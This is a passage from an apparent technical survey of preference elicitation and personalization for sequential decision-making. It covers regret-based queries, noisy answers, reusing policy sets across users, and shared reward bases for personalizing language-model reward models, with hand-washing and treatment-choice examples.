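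The questions are standard gambles. If utilities run from 0 to 1, a tree with n nodes requires at most n · ⌈log₂(2n/δ)⌉ of them. This bound is very loose. The largest trees in the experiments had 18 levels and more than 10¹⁵³ policies, which puts the bound at over 12 million questions for δ = 0.1. The algorithm needed 23 on average and finished in about 65 seconds. It models the user's utility as a smooth curve with a few parameters, and the number of parameters doesn't grow with the tree.

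Asking questions during planning takes less computation than planning first, but more questions. Benabbou and Perny also tried computing every policy that might be optimal before asking anything. With 12 levels, this took 9.4 questions and 12 minutes, compared with 19.7 questions and about one second when they asked during planning. With 14 levels, computing the policies first had not finished after five hours. Asking during planning takes more questions because the system settles early decisions one at a time, so it has to ask about some that later turn out not to matter.

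### Updating the stored policies between answers

A system can also prepare a list of nondominated policies in advance, as described earlier, and use it to compute regret after each answer. The full list is often too long for this, and a short one leaves an error ε. Regan and Boutilier solved this problem in 2011 by changing the list during the interview:

1. Compute minimax regret with the current list.
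2. Choose a bound query with the current-solution rule, and ask it.
3. Use the answer to shrink ℛ.
4. Remove the policies that are no longer best for any reward in ℛ.
5. Use the freed space to add policies with the region vertex algorithm, which looks for the rewards where the list is weakest.
6. Stop when the computed regret plus ε is low enough. Otherwise, repeat.

To decide whether to remove a policy f from the list, the system solves a linear program to check whether there is a feasible reward at which f is at least as good as every other policy on the list. It can often skip this step, because f stays if the system has stored the reward for which it originally found f and that reward is still in ℛ.

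Suppose the list for hand-washing contains only P1 and P3, and the answers have narrowed w to between 0.4 and 0.5. Each policy is better than the other in part of that range, so the system cannot yet remove either. Once it adds P2, which beats both throughout the range, it can drop P1 and P3, leaving a shorter list and zero error.

Regan and Boutilier tested the loop on a version of COACH with a 14-step task. At each moment, COACH can wait, give one of five increasingly intrusive prompts, or call a caregiver. Twelve unknown numbers set the rewards for finishing and making progress and the penalties for delay and prompting. The initial list contained less than 5% of the nondominated policies, few enough to compute regret within a second. The elicitation algorithm then had ten seconds to improve the list while it waited for each answer.

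With the updated list, the system found the optimal policy after about 60 questions, or five per unknown number. It took about 12 questions to cut the guaranteed limit on regret to 20% of its initial level, compared with almost 35 with a fixed list. With the fixed list, the limit stopped falling at roughly 18% after about 40 questions, and further answers could not lower it because the list lacked the policies that now mattered.

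### When answers can be wrong

The "caregivers" in the COACH experiment and the users in the 2009 tests and the interactive value iteration tests were programs that always answered correctly. If each answer had a 3% chance of being wrong, the error rate Boutilier assumed in 2002, the chance of answering 60 questions without a mistake would be about 16%. Every mistake adds a false constraint. Weng, Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier point out in *Interactive Q-Learning with Ordinal Rewards and Unreliable Tutor* that ℛ may then become empty, because no reward satisfies all the constraints. An empty ℛ at least reveals that something is wrong, but if ℛ shrinks around the wrong rewards instead, the system will report zero regret and stop.

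Later errors are more likely but less harmful. Each time the system halves a gap, the next b tends to be closer to the user's true reward, which makes the question harder to answer correctly. But a late error excludes the true reward by only a small margin, while an early one can remove half the range and leave the true reward far outside what remains.

Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer protects against random errors but not systematic misunderstandings. If errors were independent, this would raise the chance of getting all 60 constraints right from 16% to about 85%, but it would take 180 questions.

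Weng and colleagues instead fit a Bradley–Terry model, in which close comparisons are more error-prone, to all the answers so far. They refit it to many random resamples of the answers to see how much the estimates vary. When the system has to compare two actions, it computes the lowest and highest probability that the user prefers the first. If both are on the same side of 1/2, it relies on the model. Otherwise it asks the user. In tests with 100 to 500 states, the average loss compared with always asking was under 1%. The system still asked the user to make roughly a tenth or more of the comparisons, which could mean thousands of questions over the 100,000 learning steps in each run.

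A model like this never rules out a reward, so the system needs a stopping rule other than low worst-case regret. One option is Boutilier's, which compares a question's expected benefit with the burden of asking it.

Choosing the next question also becomes harder in combinatorial problems. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard, 2020) updates a probability distribution after each noisy answer and solves a mixed-integer program to find the next question. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025) argues that this kind of computation is too slow for a live conversation when the underlying problem is NP-hard. Its method calls a solver only to produce new solutions, not to select questions.

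### Comparing, ranking and clustering

In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) allowed for noise and also tested their questions on people. Their system starts with a set of good policies and looks for the user's favorite. It models the user's utility with a Gaussian process, which gives an estimate and a margin of uncertainty for every policy. The model does not assume that utility is a weighted sum of the objectives. Each round introduces the policy with the largest expected improvement over the best one so far. The user then compares it with the current favorite, inserts it into a ranking of all the policies seen, or sorts the policies into a best one, good ones and bad ones.

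With simulated users and five objectives, ranking and clustering led to better policies than pairwise comparisons, and did so sooner, especially when the answers were noisy. A ranking gives the system the same number of comparisons and also a complete order, and users can move earlier items if they change their minds.

With 50 people recruited online, the advantage disappeared. They chose among job offers that differed in salary, probation period and days of working from home. In the one minute allowed for each type of question, they answered about 15 pairwise questions but only 8 to 10 of the others, and all three types led to jobs of similar quality. Participants still preferred ranking most often, although slightly more of them found it too much effort. They were following a written description of someone else's preferences, so the study measured how well they could apply a known preference,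 not whether the questions helped them work out their own.

Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam used their own judgment to choose among 75 ways to control traffic in a busy area, with 11 objectives for delays and queues. One answered 22 pairwise questions and 8 ranking questions before being satisfied, and the other answered 20 and 12. Both preferred ranking. They chose the same plan when ranking but different plans when comparing pairs, so at least one expert's choice differed between the two formats.

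## Serving many users of one domain

Suppose 1,000 families use the same hand-washing system. The dynamics, the reward vectors, and the stored policies with their value vectors are the same for every family, so the system can compute them before the first family arrives. Each family's answers then narrow the range of weights it might have. To choose a policy, the system multiplies the stored value vectors by the family's weights and picks the policy with the highest result.

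In the hand-washing example, the region vertex algorithm found P1 (prompt at once), P2 (wait, then prompt) and P3 (never prompt) by solving five MDPs. It solves only those five whether it serves one family or 1,000, while a system that planned separately for each of 1,000 families would solve at least 1,000. Each family then makes at most two comparisons between policies. If the families' weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 375 families prefer P1 to P2 and can stop after that comparison, and the other 625 need a second.

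Neural networks that take the weights as an input divide the work the same way. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (2019) trains a single model for all linear preferences. One application is dialogue systems, where some users want short conversations and others want informative ones.

### When a stored set saves time

Alizadeh and colleagues compared this approach with Weng and Zanuttini's interactive value iteration, which starts planning from scratch for each user. Alizadeh and colleagues' system first builds an approximate set of nondominated policies. For each new user, it lists the pairs of policies it cannot yet rank, draws 1,000 possible weight vectors at random, and asks the user about the pair that divides those vectors most evenly. It then drops the losing policy and every pair that includes it.

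The table gives averages over 50 simulated users and five random MDPs with 128 states and five actions each. Both methods left users with about the same loss.

| Reward dimensions | Questions, stored set | Questions, from scratch | Seconds to build the set | Seconds per user, stored set | Seconds per user, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 17.8 | 58 | 0.9 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 16.0 | 42.2 | 3,110 | 229 | 7.0 |
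| 4 | 15.7 | 67.8 | 893 | 96 | 5.3 |

With two dimensions, the stored set saves nine seconds of computing per user, so by the seventh user it has made up for the minute spent building it. With three or four dimensions, it never saves computing time, because searching the set takes much longer than planning from scratch. In three dimensions, the set contains about 154 policies, which form almost 12,000 pairs, and the system checks the remaining pairs against 1,000 weight vectors before each question. A coarser set of 43 policies cut the search to 36 seconds but more than doubled the average loss, from 0.15 to 0.34.

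Users still answer far fewer questions. In three dimensions, the stored set reduces a user's total waiting and answering time if each question takes more than about 8.5 seconds to answer, which seems likely for a comparison of two policies. The wait comes from how this algorithm selects questions, and a system could store the same policies but select questions differently.

### Learning the weights from a few reference policies

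The algorithm of Shao and colleagues does not search a set of policies at all. It estimates the user's weights by asking about a few reference policies, at most one per objective, and then solves the MDP for those weights. With k objectives, it works as follows:

1. Pick a benchmark. For each objective, find the policy that maximizes that objective alone. The user compares these policies, and the favorite becomes the benchmark.
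2. Find policies whose value vectors span the space of all achievable ones, which means that every achievable value vector is a sum of multiples of theirs. To do this, take directions at right angles to all the value vectors found so far, and add the policy that reaches furthest along one of them. Repeat until no policy reaches any further.
3. Find value ratios. For each of these other policies, find the number α for which it is worth α times as much to the user as the benchmark.
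4. Solve for the weights. Each ratio gives one linear equation, and fixing the sum of the weights gives the last one.

Step 2 is needed because the value vectors of the k policies from step 1 may not span the space. For example, one policy might be the best on two objectives.

Suppose a user with equal weights values P1 at 6 and P3 at 5.5. P1 and P3 maximize completion and independence respectively, so the user compares these two, and P1 becomes the benchmark because the user values it more. The direction (−1, 5) is at right angles to P1's value vector, (10, 2). P3 scores highest along this direction, with 43 against 34 for P4 (prompt after a long fixed delay) and 28 for P2, so P3 is the other reference policy.

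The user's choice between P1 and P3 shows which is better but not by how much. To measure the difference, the system dilutes P1 by following it with probability α and doing nothing otherwise, which is worth 6α to this user. The user is indifferent between this mixture and P3 when α = 5.5/6, or about 0.917. The weights must therefore satisfy

0.917 · (10w₁ + 2w₂) = 2w₁ + 9w₂

This simplifies to 7.17w₁ = 7.17w₂, so the two weights are equal. The system then solves the MDP for equal weights and finds P2, a policy the user has never seen.

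In practice, the system finds α by repeatedly halving a range. When α is above 1, it dilutes the other policy instead of the benchmark. Suppose the user cannot distinguish options whose values differ by 0.1 or less. The search starts at 4 and then tries 2, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.9375 and 0.90625, where the user calls the options indistinguishable. This rough ratio gives an estimated weight on completion of 0.504, which is close enough to select P2.

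That takes nine comparisons, whereas two would have been enough with the stored set. The method is more useful when there are thousands of nondominated policies, because the number of comparisons depends on the number of objectives rather than the number of policies. Diluting the policies is essential because, as Shao and colleagues note, earlier work implies that if users can compare only the items on a fixed list, the number of comparisons may have to grow in proportion to the list's length.

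### Guarantees and the cost per user

Let ε be the smallest difference in value that the user can notice. The algorithm needs O(k log(k/ε)) comparisons: k − 1 to pick the benchmark and O(log(k/ε)) for each ratio. Halving ε therefore adds about one comparison per objective.

The ratios are reliable because the benchmark's value cannot be too low. On each objective, the policy that maximizes it does at least as well as the user's best policy, so the values of the k maximizing policies add up to at least v*, the value of the best policy. At least one of them must therefore be worth v*/k or more. The user may fail to notice some differences between policies, but the benchmark is still worth at least v*/(2k) if ε ≤ v*/(2k). The error in each ratio is then at most 4k²ε/v*.

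The bounds on the user's final loss are weaker. There are two versions of the algorithm, with d ≤ k reference policies:

- using all reference policies: O((√k + 1)^(d + 14/3) · ε^(1/3))
- leaving out directions in which every policy has only a small component: O(k^(13/6) · ε^(1/3))

Ignoring constants, going from three to six objectives multiplies the bound for all reference policies by more than 200, but multiplies the bound that leaves out directions by only about 4.5. Leaving out directions requires a threshold δ for what counts as "small", and a good δ depends on ε, which the system must estimate first.

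The cube root means that to halve the guaranteed loss, the user would have to notice differences one-eighth as large. This cube root comes from the choice of δ. Leaving out directions in which no policy reaches further than δ adds a loss proportional to δ, while errors in the remaining ratios add a loss proportional to ε/δ². The terms δ and ε/δ² are equal when δ = ε^(1/3). The real loss may be much smaller. Shao and colleagues give an example in which the estimated weights can be very wrong but every policy's estimated value is within about 2.4ε of the truth, because no policy reaches far in the direction of the error. They leave open whether this holds in general.

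For n users, the total running time is

O((k³ + n) · H|S|²|A| + nk log(k/ε))

where H is the number of steps and H|S|²|A| is the time needed to solve one ordinary MDP. The user's answers affect the choice of reference policies only through the benchmark, and there are at most k possible benchmarks. The system can therefore prepare all the sets of reference policies in advance by solving on the order of k³ MDPs. After that, each user requires one more MDP, for their final policy. With three objectives and 1,000 users, that makes about 27 + 1,000 MDPs, compared with 9 × 1,000 if the system started again for each user. (These counts also leave out constants.) The weighted runs that represent the reference policies on screen can be reused too.

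The thousandth user answers as many comparison questions as the first, unless the system has learned something from earlier users, such as the shared reward basis described in the next section.

### How much depends on the assumptions

These guarantees require known dynamics, known objectives, linear weights, a "do nothing" option that is worth zero, and answers that never contradict the weights. Dilution makes the linearity assumption especially doubtful. At α = 0.917, the diluted version of P1 skips the wash one time in twelve. A family that insists on clean hands every time will reject this mixture whatever its weights are, and the system will wrongly treat the refusal as evidence about how the family values completion.

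Doing nothing may also be worth less than zero. Suppose a family gives completion a weight of 0.65, so that P1 is best for them, but an unwashed person is 2 points worse for them than in the model. They will be indifferent at α = 0.70 instead of 0.62. The system will then estimate their weight as 0.60 and give them P2, which is 0.2 points worse for them than P1. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the option requires knowledge of the domain. For coffee, they suggest diluting with water.

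Other reference points can replace it. The user with equal weights ranks P2 above P1 and P1 above P3, and is indifferent between P1 and a mixture that uses P2 a third of the time and P3 otherwise. This indifference also gives an equation for the weights, 6.33w₁ = 6.33w₂, and every option involves a policy that somebody might want. However, the published bounds do not cover this version.

A single wrong answer can make the search for α fail. If the user with equal weights wrongly prefers the mixture at α = 0.75, the system concludes that α is below 0.75 and searches only there. It then keeps approaching 0.75 without finding a mixture that the user cannot distinguish from P3. The lack of a result shows that something is wrong, so a practical version could limit the length of the search and go back to earlier questions.

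### Exploring before anyone has stated a preference

If the dynamics are unknown, the system has to learn them by exploring. Repeating this for every user would be wasteful, and the system cannot know future users' preferences in advance. Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, therefore have the system explore first, without any preferences, and then plan for each user's preferences without collecting new data.

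During exploration, the system counts how often it has tried each action in each state and gives rarely tried pairs a larger bonus. It ignores the objectives and plans to collect as much bonus as possible, which sends it to the parts of the domain it has explored least. When a user arrives with a weight vector w, the system uses its estimated dynamics to plan for the weighted reward plus a smaller bonus. Because the exploration bonus is larger than the planning bonus, the planning error for any w is at most a constant multiple of the bonus collected during exploration. Over K runs, the total bonus grows roughly as √K, so the average error shrinks as 1/√K.

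If ε now stands for the largest loss that the designer will accept for any user, the number of runs needed is, apart from constants and logarithms,

min{k, |S|} · H³|S||A| / ε²

The guarantee then holds with high probability for every weight vector, including those of the most unusual users. Wu and colleagues also prove that no method can do better by more than a factor of H in the worst case. Preparing for every conceivable reward function takes a number of runs proportional to |S|² instead of k|S|. With 128 states, preparing for only three objectives therefore reduces the exploration by a factor of about 43.

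For 10 steps, 128 states, five actions, three objectives and a loss of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, the formula still gives about 7.7 million runs. No care home could carry out that many experimental hand-washes, and many of the policies tried would be bad for the person washing their hands. The bound covers the worst case, but exploration of this kind probably belongs in a simulator. In *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026), the learner samples every state-action pair in a simulator equally often and then answers every preference query from that one dataset.

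A system can also learn while it serves users. In another setting that Wu and colleagues analyze, a new user states their weights before each run, and the system's loss is how far it falls short of the best policy for that user. The average loss per user falls as √(min{k, |S|} · H²|S||A|/K), again apart from logarithms, with early users bearing most of the loss. With three objectives, the system needs about three times as many runs to reach a given average loss as it would if everyone had the same weights.

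This approach can also work with nonlinear preferences. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) separates exploration from planning for Tchebycheff scalarization, a nonlinear rule that scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal value on any objective. But the system still has to elicit the preferences, and errors in the dynamics model add to errors in the weights. Shao and colleagues suggest learning a model first, then running their algorithm on it, and the final loss depends on both sources of error.

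### When the domain changes

If a washroom gets an automatic tap, the stored policies and their value vectors are out of date. The families' weights are still valid, as long as completion and independence still mean the same thing. A full reward table is riskier to reuse, because it can contain information about the old dynamics.

Reward shaping illustrates this risk. It adds rewards for progress so that a learning algorithm finds a good policy sooner. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that additions of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) never change the best policy, where Φ assigns a number to each state. In the earlier example of a person stalled at one step, let γ be 0.8, let each prompt subtract 0.4 from the reward, and let Φ be 5 for "done" and 0 for "stalled". A prompt succeeds with probability 3/4, so the addition for prompting averages 0.8 × 3/4 × 5 = 3 points. The same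 calculation gives 1 point for waiting and −1 for each moment spent in "done".

| | Prompt | Wait | Done | Always prompt | Always wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | −0.4 | 0 | 1 | 3.25 | 2.5 |
| Shaped reward | 2.6 | 1 | 0 | 3.25 | 2.5 |

The last two columns show that each policy has the same value under both rewards, so comparing policies in this domain cannot show which reward table is the user's. Suppose the next person ignores prompts, so that prompting works no better than waiting. Under the original reward, always prompting is worth 1.5 and always waiting is still worth 2.5. The shaped table still includes a reward for the progress each prompt used to bring, so always prompting appears to be worth 6.5, and the system prompts endlessly. Shaping is safe if the designer adds it after elicitation and recomputes it for each new domain.

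Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how many demonstrations a system needs before it can apply one person's rewards in new domains. The total reward in each task is R + θ, where R is the known reward for that task, such as parking a car, and θ is an unknown reward that stays the same across tasks, such as the value of courtesy to other drivers. Rewards here depend only on the state, which excludes the shaped table above. Two versions of θ lead to the same best policies in every task if and only if they differ by a constant. Doubling θ would not change the best policies if θ were the whole reward, but it can change them here because it gives θ more weight relative to R.

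If the system can design the tasks, it can find every entry of θ to within ε from O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations, regardless of the number of states. In each state, the person chooses between staying and moving to a reference state worth 0. The choice shows whether θ plus the known R is above or below 0 in that state, and the system adjusts R in the next task to halve the remaining range. If all entries lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find them to within 0.01. But with 128 states, each demonstration contains 127 separate choices, and people in real washrooms do not have these actions available.

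The more realistic case is that the tasks arrive in any order, even the least convenient one. The system proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal loses more than ε. The system keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that contains all plausible values of θ, and acts as if its center were correct. Each mistake rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the system draws the smallest new ellipsoid around what is left. With d unknown numbers, it makes at most

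2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d/ε)

mistakes. With an allowed loss of 0.1 on the authors' normalized scale, that is about 100 mistakes for three unknown weights and almost 200,000 for the 127 unknown rewards of a domain with 128 states. Amin and colleagues prove that on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes are unavoidable in the worst case. The system may never learn θ exactly, since a person who faces the same task every day reveals nothing new, but it then has no need to know more.

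This guarantee assumes that θ stays fixed and that demonstrations are optimal. A caregiver new to the routine may demonstrate a better way of washing in June than she did in January, even though what she wants hasn't changed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer rewards from people who are still learning, and points out that earlier methods that allow for suboptimal behavior still assume the behavior stays the same over time.

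Users can also change the domain. Suppose a family has equal weights, but the father responds poorly to prompts, so that P1 gives (8, 2) in their home instead of (10, 2). If they answer from experience, they value P1 at 5 and P3 at 5.5. A system that still assumes (10, 2) will estimate their weight on completion as 0.43 and mistake the father's poor response to prompts for a preference for independence. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026) studies repeated one-step choices by many users and assumes that preferences and outcomes are independent. Its example is that a guest's preferences do not affect a hotel's location. In hand-washing, frailty may well affect both preferences and outcomes, so the system should estimate each person's response to prompts separately from the family's weights.

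### Showing the trade-offs instead of asking about them

A system can also leave the weights to the user. Lizotte (2011), in *Inverse Preference Elicitation for Sequential Decision Making*, computes the range of weights for which each available treatment is best and shows these ranges to doctors and patients. For hand-washing, such a display would show the ranges of w in which P1, P2 and P3 are best. Lizotte doubts that the usual elicitation questions work, and objects that they are unrelated to the available treatments.

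The application is schizophrenia, where some drugs relieve symptoms better and others cause less weight gain. The data come from CATIE, a trial with 1,460 patients, most of whom were randomly assigned a treatment twice. For the later decision, the estimated value of each treatment is a straight line in the weight, so it is enough to compute the two ends. For the earlier decision, the value of continuing optimally consists of several straight pieces, and the method repeats the estimate only at the weights where the pieces meet. The result covers all users at once. In simplified form, it looks like this:

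| Initial symptoms | Strong preference for symptom relief | Mild preference for symptom relief | Mild preference for weight control | Strong preference for weight control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Olanzapine | Olanzapine or ziprasidone | Ziprasidone | Ziprasidone |
| Moderate | Olanzapine | Olanzapine or ziprasidone | Ziprasidone | Ziprasidone |
| Bad | Olanzapine | Olanzapine | Risperidone or ziprasidone | Ziprasidone |

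Patients with strong preferences can find their treatment in the table without putting a number on those preferences, and everyone can see how much the choice depends on the trade-off. Patients in the middle columns still have to judge how strong their preference is, so elicitation is still somewhat difficult for them. A table like this also becomes hard to read with more than two objectives.

Lizotte and Laber later dropped the assumptions that preferences are linear and stay fixed between decisions, and offered every treatment that could be part of a Pareto-optimal plan. For the first treatment in CATIE, this raised the average number of options from 2.26 to 4.14 out of five. They prefer the method that offers more choice if both are acceptable, but a list that excludes, on average, less than one treatment in five does little to narrow a doctor's decision. A stricter version, which offers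 2.56 options on average, keeps only treatments that are good choices whatever plan the patient follows later, and ignores differences too small to matter in practice.

The extra flexibility also requires more computation, because the value of today's treatment depends on which of many later plans the patient will follow. For one group of patients, there were more than 10¹²⁴ possible rules for choosing the second treatment. Lizotte and Laber reduced these to 1,213 by keeping only rules that their statistical model could have produced for some reward. The worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This was manageable for a trial with two treatment phases, but it would not be for a hand-washing system that decides every few seconds whether to prompt.

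## Predicting a new user's trade-offs from earlier users

A hand-washing system that has served 999 families has a long record of what families want, but none of the methods in the last section would use that record to ask the thousandth family fewer questions. The crudest way to use it is to pool it, treating all the answers as if one person had given them and serving everyone the policy that suits this average person.

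### Why pooling fails

Suppose the system has two users, with weights on completion of w = 0.8 and w = 0.2. The average weight, 0.5, selects P2 (wait, then prompt), which is not the best policy for either user. The first user gets 7 instead of 8.4 from P1 (prompt at once), a loss of 1.4. The second gets 7 instead of 7.6 from P3 (never prompt), a loss of 0.6. Better averaging would not help, because P2 is already the best compromise, with a combined value of 14 compared with 12 for P1 and 11 for P3. Both users lose because the system gives them the same policy.

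*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. Always giving the majority's answer disappoints 49% of people, and choosing at random in those proportions disappoints everyone about half the time. A system that can tell the two groups apart can give each person the answer they prefer.

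Pooling is most common today in language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Further training pushes the language model toward responses that the reward model scores highly. The usual reward model does not use information about who made each comparison.

This can be worse than averaging, because a comparison shows which option a person prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a single reward model fitted to such data ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it wins against the others. This happens because the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model predicts as many wins for each option as that option actually had, so options with more wins get higher scores.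 The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair is equally likely to be compared.

Suppose 60% of families have w = 0.65, the other 40% have w = 0, and each family always chooses the policy that is better for it.

| Policy | Value at w = 0.65 | Value at w = 0 | Average value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, prompt at once | 7.20 | 2.0 | 5.12 | 60% |
| P2, wait, then prompt | 7.00 | 7.0 | 7.00 | 53% |
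| P3, never prompt | 4.45 | 9.0 | 6.27 | 40% |
| P4, prompt after a long delay | 5.26 | 7.6 | 6.20 | 47% |

P1 wins the most comparisons and has the lowest average value. The majority gain only 0.2 from having P1 instead of P2, while the minority lose 5, but each comparison counts the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar case, a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. They also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. (If the disagreement is spread in the same way around every option, the two rankings do generally agree.)

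Their remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each response. They trained it on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Differences between responses accounted for 53% of the variation in its scores, compared with 89% and 77% when they trained it on each kind of comparison separately. A drop like this reveals that a dataset contains conflicting standards, but a system still has to find out which standard a particular user holds.

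### Priors over users

Earlier users can also supply a starting guess, which the new user's answers then correct. In 2000, Urszula Chajewska and Daphne Koller proposed treating a person's utilities as random variables, with a distribution learned from records of other people. They modeled the population as a mixture of groups and could learn this mixture even if each earlier person had answered only some of the questions. With Ronald Parr, they used such a distribution to pick the question with the highest value of information, and stopped asking once the expected loss from a wrong recommendation was small enough.

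A prior can save questions even in the hand-washing example. Suppose 80% of earlier families had w below 2/7, 10% were in the middle range and 10% were above 5/8. If the system first asks a new family to compare P2 with P3, it can stop after one question 80% of the time. It needs 1.2 questions on average, compared with 1.9 if it starts with P1 and P2.

With more objectives, most of the benefit comes from correlations between users' weights. If the weights on two objectives have a correlation of 0.8 among earlier users, a linear prediction from the first weight removes 64% of the variance in the second. Asking a new user about the first objective therefore also reduces much of the uncertainty about the second.

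Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, apply this idea to language models. A physical therapist and a patient may both ask how to treat back pain, but they want very different answers, and neither is likely to explain this unprompted. The method, CAPE, may ask five questions before it answers, each about one criterion such as technical detail or tone. It predicts the user's preference v on every other criterion by linear regression:

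v = β · z + noise

Here z encodes the questions asked so far and the user's answers, and earlier users' preferences determine the coefficients β. For instance, CAPE may next ask a user who rejects a conversational tone about formal definitions, and a user who likes one about humor.

The tests covered four domains, each with 100 problems and 50 simulated users per problem. CAPE considered 15 criteria per problem, and a user typically cared about only two to four of them. A language model scored the responses. In the table, 0 is the score of a response written without information about the user, and 100 is the score of one written with the user's full list of preferences.

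| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, five questions | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Average preferences, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| CAPE, five questions | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

CAPE, which has about 12,000 parameters, averages 80.8, compared with 68.5 for an 8-billion-parameter language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. In mathematics, the language model ended up asking every user the same questions. It was from 2024 and small for a language model, so the margin doesn't show how current models would do.

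The middle row shows that using the average preferences of earlier users, without asking anything, already scores 75.5 on average. CAPE's five questions add about five points, and most of that gain depends on the correlations. When Bose and colleagues removed the correlations, further questions improved only slowly on the average preferences. Choosing the questions well mattered less, since five chosen questions did about as well as six random ones.

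Two features of the experiment favor CAPE. The simulated users never contradict themselves, and CAPE learns from earlier users' complete lists of preferences. A simulator can easily produce complete lists, but real people would have to answer a question about every criterion. Chajewska and Koller's method could learn from partial records, which are closer to what a working system would have.

### A shared reward basis

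CAPE also needs somebody to write the list of criteria. A shared reward basis replaces that list with a small set of reward functions learned from many users' comparisons. If x is a prompt and y a response, the reward for user u is

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

where φ(x, y) is a list of scores that is the same for everyone and w_u is the user's weight vector. This is the weighted sum of the earlier sections, except that now both the weights and the objectives are unknown.

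It may seem surprising that anyone can learn objectives without naming them. The values of the four hand-washing policies show how it works:

| User | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, w = 0.2 | 3.6 | 7 | 7.6 | 6.88 |
| B, w = 0.8 | 8.4 | 7 | 3.4 | 4.72 |
| C, w = 0.65 | 7.2 | 7 | 4.45 | 5.26 |

C's row is a quarter of A's row plus three-quarters of B's. Every other user's row is also a combination of these two, so A and B can serve as the basis, and the system needs only one number to describe a new user. It does not need to identify the underlying objectives, completion and independence. A user with w = 0.9 also fits, with weights of −1/6 on A and 7/6 on B, so a method that forbids negative weights cannot represent this user with this basis.

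The basis isn't unique. Any two different users could have served as the basis, and in general we can transform the functions in φ by any invertible matrix and adjust the weights to keep every reward the same. A basis function that looks like "formality" may therefore be an arbitrary result of the fit.

In practice, the system sees comparisons, not tables of values. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, fit the basis and the weights together by minimizing

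Σ_u (1/n_u) · Σ log(1 + exp(−w_u · (φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻))))

where the inner sum runs over the n_u comparisons by user u, in which y⁺ is the response the user chose and y⁻ the one they rejected. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a separate reward for each user. A frozen reward model first turns each prompt and response into 4,096 numbers, and φ is a linear function of these. With eight basis functions, all users share 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 parameters, and each user adds eight weights, which must be non-negative and sum to 1.

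For a new user, LoRe keeps φ fixed and fits only w_u. This problem is convex, so a simple search finds the best weights. Fitting φ and the weights together is harder because they multiply each other, and the result can depend on where the search starts. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, therefore start with a singular value decomposition, which uses a few basis rows to approximate the table of who preferred what. They then refine the result with the Bradley–Terry model and a penalty on large weights. When they started from random values instead, the results varied much more from run to run.

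The method of Shenfeld and colleagues needs several people to judge the same pairs of responses, which few datasets provide. PRISM, a collection of comparisons by 1,500 people from many countries, has no such overlap because its participants judged responses in their own conversations. To use PRISM, the researchers had to add judgments by language models simulating users.

Barreto and colleagues, who developed the same kind of model independently, ask how many people should supply the comparisons. Suppose m raters judge n pairs each. For a fixed model and large m, the difference between its error on this data and its error on the whole population is, with high probability, at most about

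√(2g · (A/n + B) / m)

where A measures how much the model's error varies between one person's answers, B measures how much the average error varies between people, and g depends only on the desired confidence. More answers per person reduce only the first term, so with a fixed number of raters the bound never reaches zero. If A is 0.04 and B is 0.01, for example, 3,000 raters who judge one pair each give a bound about 4.6 times smaller than 30 raters who judge 100 pairs each. But a single answer reveals very little about the rater's own weights, so a system that has to learn those weights too will want more than one answer from each person.

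### How few answers a new user needs

In the LoRe experiments, new users supplied an average of 3.9 comparisons each in PRISM, nine in a simulated dataset and 50 in a dataset of summaries. On PRISM, LoRe reportedly predicted 71.0% of held-out choices correctly, compared with 62.5% for a single shared reward model.

Shenfeld and colleagues choose each question to reduce uncertainty about the user's weights, and 15 such questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. In a test with 28 volunteers, the system learned each person's weights from 15 comparisons. Each volunteer then made 15 more comparisons between a GPT-4o response and a version of it adapted to those weights. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

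This is encouraging, particularly because the basis came entirely from simulated users. But the study compared adapted responses only with unadapted ones. If most volunteers preferred shorter answers, for example, responses adapted to another volunteer's weights might have won nearly as often.

Barreto and colleagues simulated raters who either like or dislike each of 13 features of a response, such as its length, which makes 8,192 possible raters. With ten answers from a new rater, their model predicted about 70% of that rater's choices. They also adapted only the last layer of an ordinary reward model, trained without data on who made each comparison, but it did no better than the unadapted model. In this test, at least, adapting to a new rater helped only when the features came from training that distinguished between raters.

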